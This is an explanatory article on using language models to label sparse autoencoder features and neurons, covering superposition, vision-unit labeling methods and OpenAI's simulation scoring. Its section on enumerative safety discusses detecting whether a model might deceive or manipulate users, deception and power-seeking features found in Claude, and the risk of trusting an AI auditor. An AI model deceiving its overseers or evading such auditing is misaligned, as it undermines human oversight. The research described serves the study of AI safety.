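# Using language models to label the features of sparse dictionaries

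## Sparse dictionaries and why people cannot read them all

Automated feature labeling uses language models to write short natural-language descriptions of the internal parts of a neural network. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The parts are usually entries in a sparse dictionary, a collection of thousands or millions of patterns that a small auxiliary network extracts from the activity of a larger one. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers could do this for models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, but it is still an open question whether the method yields a complete understanding of a model.

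### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a single unit that produces one activation. The network under study is called the subject model. Much of the work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses Pythia-70M, a small open model that carries 512 activations per token from layer to layer.

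An obvious way to study a model is to take one neuron at a time, collect the text that strongly activates it, and look for what the passages have in common. This works for some neurons, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer can infer little about the text just from seeing that the language-model neuron is active.

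The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard trained tiny networks on artificial data built from patterns they had chosen. When five patterns all occurred often, a network with only two dimensions to store them in kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the patterns were rare, the network stored extra ones along overlapping directions, which caused some interference. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap does little harm if the patterns seldom occur together.

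Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. They abandoned the approach because training can favor polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one pattern, even when nothing is in superposition. For example, a model might have a single on-off neuron and four equally common patterns to distinguish, with only one pattern present at a time and each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one pattern only, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two patterns, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

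### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activity

The alternative is to leave the subject model alone and decompose its activations afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this in two stages. Its encoder takes the list of activations for a token, written as a vector x, and computes one number for each entry i in the dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions:

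x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each entry is a feature (some papers say latent). The number fᵢ is the feature's activation, and the feature is active when that number is above zero. The weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ determine which inputs make the feature active, dᵢ is its direction, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, with every dᵢ held at length 1:

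‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes the SAE toward describing each vector with few features. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some later designs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the most active features and setting the others to zero.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with directions d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), d₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and d₃ = (−1, 0). Let the encoder weights equal the directions, as in Cunningham and colleagues' design, and let the offsets and the constant be zero. For the vector (3, 4), the encoder computes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the first feature, 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 for the second, and −3 for the third, which the max sets to 0. Only the first feature is active, so the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3,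 4).

| Activations x | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Reconstruction x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (3, 4) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 0 | (4, −3) |
| (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (−2, 0) |
| (1, 4) | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | (2.28, 3.04) |

If d₁ stands for Korean text and d₂ for HTTP requests, the first neuron is polysemantic because its activation is 3 on Korean text and 4 on HTTP requests, while the features separate the two. In the last row, two patterns occur together. The vector (1, 4) is the sum of 5 × d₁ and 2 × d₃, but the encoder misses the third feature and underestimates the first. This kind of decomposition works only to the extent that overlapping patterns rarely appear on the same token.

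Features in real dictionaries can be much more specific than neurons. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one feature that is active on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of the tokens on which its activation was above 5. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They picked this feature because the script's character set makes it easy to test, so it is a favorable example.

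### Directions without names

Training an SAE neither uses nor produces words, so its features come without descriptions. The Arabic feature, for example, was identified only as A/1/3450, its place in a list. The order of the list doesn't show what the features represent either. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, according to GPT-4's labels, feature 2 is active on the letter W and words that begin with it, and feature 4 is active on legal terms and court cases. A label is a short description of this kind, which papers also call an explanation or interpretation.

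Working out what a feature tracks can take a lot of experimentation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and noticed a feature that became active when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". The feature could have been detecting typos, Python errors or several other things. The team found that it was also active on the same typo in C and Scheme, but not in English prose, and that it was active on division by zero and invalid function inputs. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. When they forced its activation to three times the observed maximum while the model processed a correct program, the model produced an error message.

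Some uses of a dictionary don't require a label for every feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that a researcher can often find the features relevant to a given task by looking at which ones become active on one or a few well-chosen prompts. The researcher must still interpret those features, and has to know what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. For that purpose, the useful labels are those of features that nobody was looking for.

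### The arithmetic of labeling by hand

Dictionaries have grown quickly. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compares its dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with those that other groups trained for Google's Gemma 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The table lists some of their sizes and how long a person would need to read every feature at one minute each, assuming a 2,000-hour working year.

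| Dictionary | Features | Hours of reading | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, smallest | 16,000 | 267 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger size | 128,000 | 2,130 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4, largest | 16 million | 267,000 | 133 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 34 million | 567,000 | 283 |

Reading the smallest dictionary would take one person about seven weeks. Reading the largest, which has 33,554,432 entries, would take about 280 years, and it covers only one layer in the middle of one model. He et al. trained dictionaries at 128 positions in Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model than GPT-4, and the larger ones alone hold nearly 17 million features in total.

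Some of this reading is avoidable. About 65% of the features in the largest Claude dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens. Reading the remaining 12 million would take 100 working years. Dropping inactive features carries a risk, though, because a feature that is inactive on one text may be active on another. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) found that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature Gemma dictionary were never active on 10 million tokens from one web corpus. On a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data, the figure was 1%.

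One minute per feature is also optimistic. The code-error feature plainly took longer, and Bricken and colleagues mention features that made no sense to them until they looked more deeply. (Reading a finished label is quicker than writing one, but it is not free.)

Larger dictionaries would take even longer to read, but there are reasons to want them. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features in the model. They also found that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the larger the dictionary must be to contain a feature for it. By their estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features. Reading those at one minute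 each would take a person more than 8,000 working years. Some of the added features in a larger dictionary split up concepts that smaller ones already cover. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary corresponds to eleven in the largest.

### Enumerative safety

For many research purposes, a sample of features is enough. Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons by scoring 100 randomly chosen examples of each. The backlog of unread features becomes a serious obstacle for a proposal called enumerative safety. Cunningham and colleagues describe its aim as explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and so guaranteeing that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive people. The idea comes from Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition, and *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) notes that the name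 came later.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal essay by a co-author of the superposition paper, gives the reasoning. People concerned with safety want to be able to say that a model will never lie or never manipulate its users. Machine learning usually measures average performance over some range of inputs, which is weak evidence about the worst case on inputs that nobody tried. Nobody can list all possible inputs, but if a model's behavior is built out of features, someone with the complete set could cover everything the model might do by going through those features. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

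A claim about every feature fails if one exception exists, so sampling does not help much. Labeling 1% of the largest Claude dictionary by hand would take almost three working years and leave more than 33 million features unread, any of which might be the one that matters. Reading them all would not settle the question either, because the dictionary leaves things out, as the London boroughs show. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* also questions the strong assumption about features on which the strategy depends. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking in Claude, but they stress that a model may represent lying without ever lying, so the important question is when such a feature becomes active. Enumerative safety is therefore a distant goal, since it needs correct labels for all features and much more, but people can already try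 to supply the labels.

Olah considered two ways to deal with having more features than people can read. If features fall into families, people could understand them in groups, much as a large database is intelligible because it has a structure. Alternatively, AI systems could read the features. He would have preferred a science that humans can carry out themselves, since anyone who relies on AI to audit AI has to ask whether the auditor is trustworthy, but he allowed that automation might prove necessary. The difficulty remains even when the task is narrowed to safety. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies only features in safety-related domains, and it still lists the "prohibitively high cost" of explaining features in detail among the main obstacles.

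### The labeling pipeline

In automated labeling, language models do the reading. The approach goes back to a 2023 procedure in which GPT-4 labeled the neurons of the older model GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues' version has three steps. First, they run the subject model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. Next, a language model called the explainer receives 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and writes a label describing what they share. For example, one feature was active in passages about being forced to retreat, circling back and returning to an earlier level, and the explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. Finally, a language model called the scorer receives the label and a mixture of passages, and has to pick out the ones on which the feature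 is active. If the label is wrong or too vague, the scorer should do little better than chance.

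## How units in vision networks were named before language models wrote the labels

Researchers began to automate the labeling of units in image networks in 2017, several years before language models could write the labels. Their methods differed mainly in which words a label could contain and which part of a unit's activity the label had to match. The same choices arise with sparse dictionaries, because a neuron and a dictionary feature both turn an input into a single number, which is how *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit.

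Most of the networks in this early work are convolutional. A convolutional unit applies one small filter at every position in an image and produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, that shows where its pattern occurs. At first people named these units by hand. Three raters each wrote a short phrase after seeing the image patches that activated a unit most, and others judged whether the phrase was valid. Zhou, Bau and colleagues noted in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) that this approach does not scale to larger networks.

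### Matching units to a fixed vocabulary

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the raters with a dataset of images that already had labels, mostly for individual pixels. The dataset, Broden, merges several existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colors. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat is labeled cat, leg and black.

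The procedure compares two sets of pixels. It first finds the threshold that a unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of its image and keeps the pixels above the threshold, which form a set M. For each concept, the dataset supplies a second set L, the pixels with that label. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two:

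IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The numerator counts the pixels in both sets, and the denominator counts those in at least one. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU if that score is above 0.04.

For example, suppose the dataset has a million pixels, so that M contains 5,000. Three concepts overlap with it as follows.

| Concept | Pixels in L | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
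|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 8,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 0.18 |
| Table | 40,000 | 1,500 | 43,500 | 0.034 |
| Bedroom | 200,000 | 5,000 | 200,000 | 0.025 |

The unit gets the label "lamp", although only 40% of M lies on lamps and M covers only a quarter of the lamp pixels. "Bedroom" fails even though it contains all of M, because most bedroom pixels lie outside M. No concept that covers more than 125,000 pixels in this dataset could pass, however well the unit tracked it, because 5,000 divided by 125,000 is 0.04.

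The number of units that receive a name therefore depends on the cutoff, though Bau and colleagues found that changing it did not alter how networks ranked against one another. Their test with human raters is more informative. The raters judged labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to classify scenes. In its last convolutional layer, people had described 194 of the 256 units, and for those units raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, people had described 57 of 96 units, and raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human descriptions. By these figures, about 54% of all units in the last layer had an automatic label that people accepted, compared with 22% in the first. Broden had few suitable words for the simple shapes and textures that the early layers respond to.

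The team also tested whether it makes sense to name single units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of the last layer, which mixes the units together without losing information. The number of distinct concepts that the layer matched fell by 80%, so concepts line up with individual units much better than with random directions. Some carefully chosen directions might match concepts better still, and people later hoped that sparse autoencoders would find them.

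The main limitation was the vocabulary. If a unit responded to something Broden lacked, it got either no name or the name of something nearby. Adding concepts meant labeling more images pixel by pixel. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) eased the problem by using a segmentation model to divide images into labeled regions. That gave them 1,825 concepts, but only ones the segmentation model had learned. They also showed that a unit with a low IoU can be a useful detector. One unit had an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes, yet a threshold on its peak activation separated airplane photographs from others with 85.6% accuracy (chance is 50%) on a dataset the network had not seen in training.

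### Combining concepts with logic

A single word can also be the wrong label for a unit that responds to several things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the labeled images and the IoU score but allowed labels to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by one concept, and repeats. Beam search can miss the best formula, so *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) develops a search that is guaranteed to find it.

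Mu and Andreas labeled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a newer network that also classified scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per label to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%. Some increase was inevitable, since a search that allows long formulas can still return a short one, but in some cases the longer label corrected a mistake. One unit's best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, scored 0.17. Longer formulas also made labels more distinctive. Fifteen units shared the one-concept label "pool table", while 97% of the three-concept labels were unique.

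Mu and Andreas used the formulas to make an early estimate of how common polysemantic units are. They read the ten-concept labels of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. This took human insight because the formulas could use only Broden's words. One unit was labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for those, so a person had to work out the connection from the images.

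The same method worked on a small language network that classified whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Here the concepts were mostly words and parts of speech. One neuron's formula included the presence of "nobody" in the second sentence, and the neuron pushed the network toward the answer "contradiction". When Mu and Andreas added "Nobody but" to the start of the second sentence "The ladies are cooking", the network wrongly switched its answer to "contradiction". This suggests that the label picked out something that matters to the network, but it is weak evidence about the neuron, because the added words affect many other neurons too. Mu and Andreas warned against treating such labels as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

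### Writing descriptions in free text

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, dropped the list of concepts. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, highlights the most active regions, and uses a captioning model to describe what those regions have in common. To train the captioner, they had people write descriptions for about 20,000 units in seven networks. Three people described each unit at eight cents a description, for about $4,800 in total pay.

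A captioner alone tends to produce safe, generic phrases. MILAN counters this by choosing the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information with the set of highlighted regions E:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term is the log of the probability that a person would use the description for these regions. The second is the log of the probability that a person would use it for any unit, which a small language model estimates from the collected descriptions. A phrase that fits almost any unit has a high p(d), so it loses much of its score. Subtracting the whole second term also penalized common words such as "the" and led to ungrammatical descriptions. MILAN therefore multiplies the second term by 0.2 and considers only 50 candidates to which the captioner assigns a high probability.

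Here is how the weight changes the choice between two descriptions, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Description | Probability for these regions | Probability for any unit | Score, weight 0 | Score, weight 0.2 | Score, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.70 | 0.69 |
| splashes of water | 0.04 | 0.0004 | −3.22 | −1.65 | 4.61 |

With no penalty, "animals" scores higher because it is the more likely caption. A penalty weight of 0.2 puts "splashes of water" slightly ahead, because people would rarely write it about any other unit.

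To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues withheld one network at a time from training and compared the method's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four networks, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, the captioner without the penalty 0.27 to 0.34, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and compositional explanations 0.01 to 0.03. So although the logical formulas in compositional explanations match a unit's activity more closely than single words do, they look little like what a person would write.

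The human descriptions of those networks' units scored just 0.17 to 0.27 against one another. MILAN learned to reproduce typical human wording, so these scores don't show that it described units better than people did. Its descriptions were shorter than the human ones (2.7 words on average, against 4.5) and much less varied. Some were plainly wrong. MILAN called brass instruments "noodle dishes" and described a unit that responded to sea life only as "similar color patterns".

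Hernandez and colleagues thought the best test of MILAN's descriptions was whether they were useful. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on ten types of object, with the correct name written in the corner of half the images. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with random, usually wrong, names in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The team deleted these units in order, starting with those that, when removed individually, least reduced accuracy on ordinary validation images. Deleting just 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the gap. When they ranked all the units in the same way, ignoring the descriptions, the gain was less than one point. The descriptions therefore gave information about what the units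 did, at least as a group. However, the team had used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting, and without them the gain was 3.1 points.

They also used MILAN to audit networks trained on photographs with blurred faces. Among units whose descriptions mentioned faces or parts of the head, they still found 142 that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in equivalent networks trained on ordinary photographs. The descriptions were used to find candidate units, and a person then checked each one.

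### Matching units to any list of words

MILAN could describe new things, but its captioner depended on a large set of human descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed this requirement by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to score how well a text fits an image. Their method needs only a collection of unlabeled images and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every word against every image. The method records a unit's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores best match those activations.

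The method's accuracy depended heavily on how the match was measured. In a test where the answers were known, it labeled only about 10% of units correctly with plain cosine similarity, which compares the two lists of numbers across all images. With the best measure, it labeled about 77% correctly. That measure uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most and, like MILAN, penalizes words that would fit many other units.

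The answers were known because the test used the final layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for one class. Given a list of the 1,000 class names and suitable images, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of these units correctly. On a scene classifier, with Broden's images and words, it was right for 58% of units, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, which had the advantage of using Broden's labels. With a collection of images that contained no dogs, CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of 118 units. It labeled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took about 55 minutes, Network Dissection more than four hours, and compositional explanations well over fourteen hours.

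Final-layer units are the easiest to name because training gives each one a role that can be named. For hidden units, crowdworkers rated how well CLIP-Dissect's labels fit the ten most activating images, and the average score was 3.57 out of 5. Randomly chosen words scored 2.61, so the raters were generous. Some errors arose because CLIP-Dissect compares whole images and ignores where a unit is active. It labeled one early-layer unit "zebra" when the unit probably detected stripes, and it missed that another responded to white backgrounds.

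### What the top activations leave out

All four methods base their labels on a unit's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect this omits. They set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. The 15 images that MILAN would use accounted for an average of 0.26% of a unit's total effect, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect would use accounted for 1.5%. These images matter more than average ones, but nearly all of a unit's effect comes from other images. One unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, and the older methods' labels left out the animals.

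Oikarinen and Weng then tried to predict each unit's activation on new images from its label alone, a test borrowed from work on language models. In the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Their own labels, weighted combinations of concepts, reached 0.38. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had instead used a separate logical formula for each of several activation ranges. This covers more of a unit's behavior, but the labels contain about 15 concepts and are hard to read.

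The focus on top activations also affected how researchers judged labels. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) objected in *CoSy* that if a label matches people's descriptions of a unit's top images, this shows only that the label fits those images. They proposed generating new images from the label and checking whether the unit responds more strongly to them than to a varied set of ordinary photographs. In their benchmark, labels were generally less accurate for lower layers than for higher ones, as raters had found for Network Dissection's labels in 2017.

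To establish what a unit does for the network, researchers have to intervene by changing its activation and observing the output, even if its label predicts its activations well. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this with a network that generates pictures of churches. They used IoU to find the 20 units that best matched trees, and removing those units cut the number of tree pixels by 53% while leaving the buildings intact. Forcing 20 "door" units to be highly active added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or sky, so the units' effect also depended on their surroundings. These experiments confirmed a few labels for groups of units. None of the four methods used interventions to choose a label, whereas the vision agent MAIA runs experiments before it describes a unit.

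## The first language-model procedure: explain, simulate and compare

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, May 9, 2023) introduced the test of predicting a unit's activations from its label, which Oikarinen and Weng borrowed for image networks. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then test each label.

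### From activations to a label

The team first ran GPT-2 XL over tens of thousands of 64-token excerpts and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of excerpts as 60,000, while *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of lecture notes, gives 50,000. For each neuron, the team then gave GPT-4, the explainer, five of the excerpts with the highest activations.

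The prompt gave GPT-4 each excerpt as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on it, including the zeros. It also contained a few solved examples, and Lee and colleagues measured its average length at 2,338 tokens. GPT-4 replied with a short label. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

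In the next step, simulation, GPT-4 acted as the scorer. It received the label and new excerpts without their activations, and estimated the neuron's activation on each token. The team then compared these estimates with the real activations. Only the label passes from the explainer to the scorer, so good estimates are evidence that the label contains information about the neuron.

### The simulation score

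The comparison uses the correlation coefficient. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the neuron's activations scores about 0. The table shows an example using the six tokens of "the lawyer went to the court". The phrase comes from an example in *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 post about using the procedure on sparse dictionaries, but the activations are invented.

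| | the | lawyer | went | to | the | court | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | |
| Simulated from "legal terms" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Simulated from "courts of law" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Simulated from "the word 'the'" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −0.61 |

For "legal terms", the real and simulated activations both average 3. The numerator is 78 and the two sums under the root are 72 and 110, so the score is 78 / √7,920, or 0.88. Halving all the simulated activations would not change the score, because correlation measures whether the real and simulated activations rise and fall together, regardless of scale. The label "courts of law" doesn't cover the lawyer but still scores 0.77, because its simulation gets the strongest activation right.

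Real scores use more text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each score is based on ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. At 64 tokens each, the excerpts give 640 pairs of simulated and actual activations. Random excerpts alone would be closer to ordinary text, but neurons tend to be active so rarely that a small random sample may contain almost no activity to predict.

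Bills and colleagues regarded a different test as the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs, and measures how much GPT-2's predictions for the next token change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

The denominator is the shift in the output distribution when the neuron is fixed at its average activation on every token. If that shift is 0.008 and the simulated activations cause a shift of 0.002, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.008 = 0.75. This test gives more weight to errors that have a larger effect on the model's output, but it takes a lot of compute. The team found that correlation was a reasonable proxy and mostly used that. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, because one language model could in principle write a label that helps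 another predict activations well but makes no sense to a human reader.

### Scores for GPT-2's neurons

Most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels with a score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700, which is still well under 1% of the neurons. A correlation of 0.8 means that the simulated activations account for 64% of the variance in the real ones on the test excerpts. Even so, Huang and colleagues found frequent errors when they checked a sample of these high-scoring labels on new sentences. OpenAI also reported that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting ones.

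Typical scores were far lower. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, even with top-activating excerpts included. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variance. Scores fell further in later layers and in larger subject models. Lee and colleagues reran the procedure on 480 neurons spread evenly over GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and got an average of 0.12. They also reran it on 480 neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's run, and these averaged only 0.23. The rerun used a weaker scorer, a version of GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the drop. Choosing neurons by their past scores also favors those that happened to do well on their ten excerpts.

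A low score can mean that the explainer missed a simple pattern, or that the neuron has no simple pattern to find. To help distinguish these cases, Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write labels. They reported that GPT-4's labels were worse, although Cunningham and colleagues describe them as very close to the average quality of labels that people wrote from similar data. If the gap was that small, much of the problem was with the neurons themselves, or with trying to summarize each one in a short phrase from a few excerpts. Bills and colleagues also invented "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known correct label, to test explainers directly.

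Letting GPT-4 revise its labels did raise scores. For example, a neuron might respond to "stop" only after "don't". If every excerpt GPT-4 sees contains "don't stop", the label "the word stop" fits them all but is too broad. To revise a label, GPT-4 writes possible counterexamples, such as a sentence about a bus stop. GPT-2 processes them, and GPT-4 rewrites the label using the neuron's activations on them. OpenAI's summary doesn't include a figure for the gain.

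Revising a label cannot add information that the activations don't show. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might make the model capitalize the next word or it might count sentences, and the same label would fit both with the same score.

### From neurons to dictionary features

Since many neurons are polysemantic, Bills and colleagues also looked for better units to label. They started with a random direction in the space of a layer's activations, had GPT-4 label it, and simulated its activations from the label. Then they held the simulated activations fixed, adjusted the direction to increase the correlation between its real activations and the simulated ones, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10 this raised the average score from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for the directions they found. But because the search optimized for the score, the high scores are weak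 evidence that the model being studied uses those directions.

A sparse autoencoder offers a fairer comparison, because its training involves no labels or scores. Later in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied OpenAI's procedure to their dictionaries for Pythia-70M. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, rescaled each feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and picked the 20 fragments on which it was most active. GPT-4 wrote a label from five of these. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones. They used GPT-3.5 because the method needs the probabilities the simulating model assigns to its possible answers, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4. They skipped features active in fewer than 20 fragments, so the rarest features got neither a label nor a score.

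Here are the first five features of one dictionary, with GPT-4's labels slightly shortened. The order of features in the dictionary is arbitrary, so nobody picked these five for their scores.

| Feature | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| 1 | Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| 2 | The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
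| 3 | The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| 4 | Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The label for feature 4 sounds at least as clear as the one for feature 3, but its score is a third as high. A low score can also come from a label that is nearly right. In the 2023 post, GPT-4 labeled one feature as the dollar sign in financial data, and the label scored 0.38. In one passage the feature's activation was 4.9 on "$", 5.5 on "£" and 3.7 on "€". A label that covered other currencies would probably have scored higher.

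Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of 150 dictionary features with those of 150 units of each of four other kinds: individual dimensions of the activations that pass between layers, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and by independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA finds directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible. In the early layers, the dictionary features had much higher average scores than all four alternatives. This advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 the features did about as well as the ICA directions, and in the final layer they were barely ahead.

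The decline could mean that sparse autoencoders work less well in later layers, but it could also come from the labeling. Features in late layers may be more complex, and their effect on the model's output often explains them best. GPT-4 was given no information about this effect, and it sometimes did poorly on patterns that depend on the tokens before or after the active one.

The comparison may also have favored the SAE's features. The offset in an SAE's encoder is usually negative, which removes weak, noisy activations from the features but not from neurons or random directions. The 2023 post tested the effect of this on an SAE for one layer of neurons. Without the offset, the features still seemed to score better than neurons and random directions. Giving neurons and random directions a similar offset made no noticeable difference to their scores on the mixed excerpts.

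The mixture of top and random excerpts can also give misleading scores. In an early test on layer 2, dictionary features scored no higher on average than individual dimensions. Some of those dimensions stayed highly active throughout passages full of numbers, so a label like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to separate those passages from random text. Suppose such a dimension has activations of 9, 7 and 8 on three tokens of a numerical passage and 1, 0 and 2 on three tokens of a random one. A scorer that guesses 8 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gets a correlation of 0.97, although it predicts none of the differences within either passage. The dictionary features scored higher on top excerpts alone and on random excerpts alone. In the later paper they also scored higher on the mixture, and they kept a smaller lead on random excerpts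 alone, mainly in early layers.

### Testing labels on weak activations

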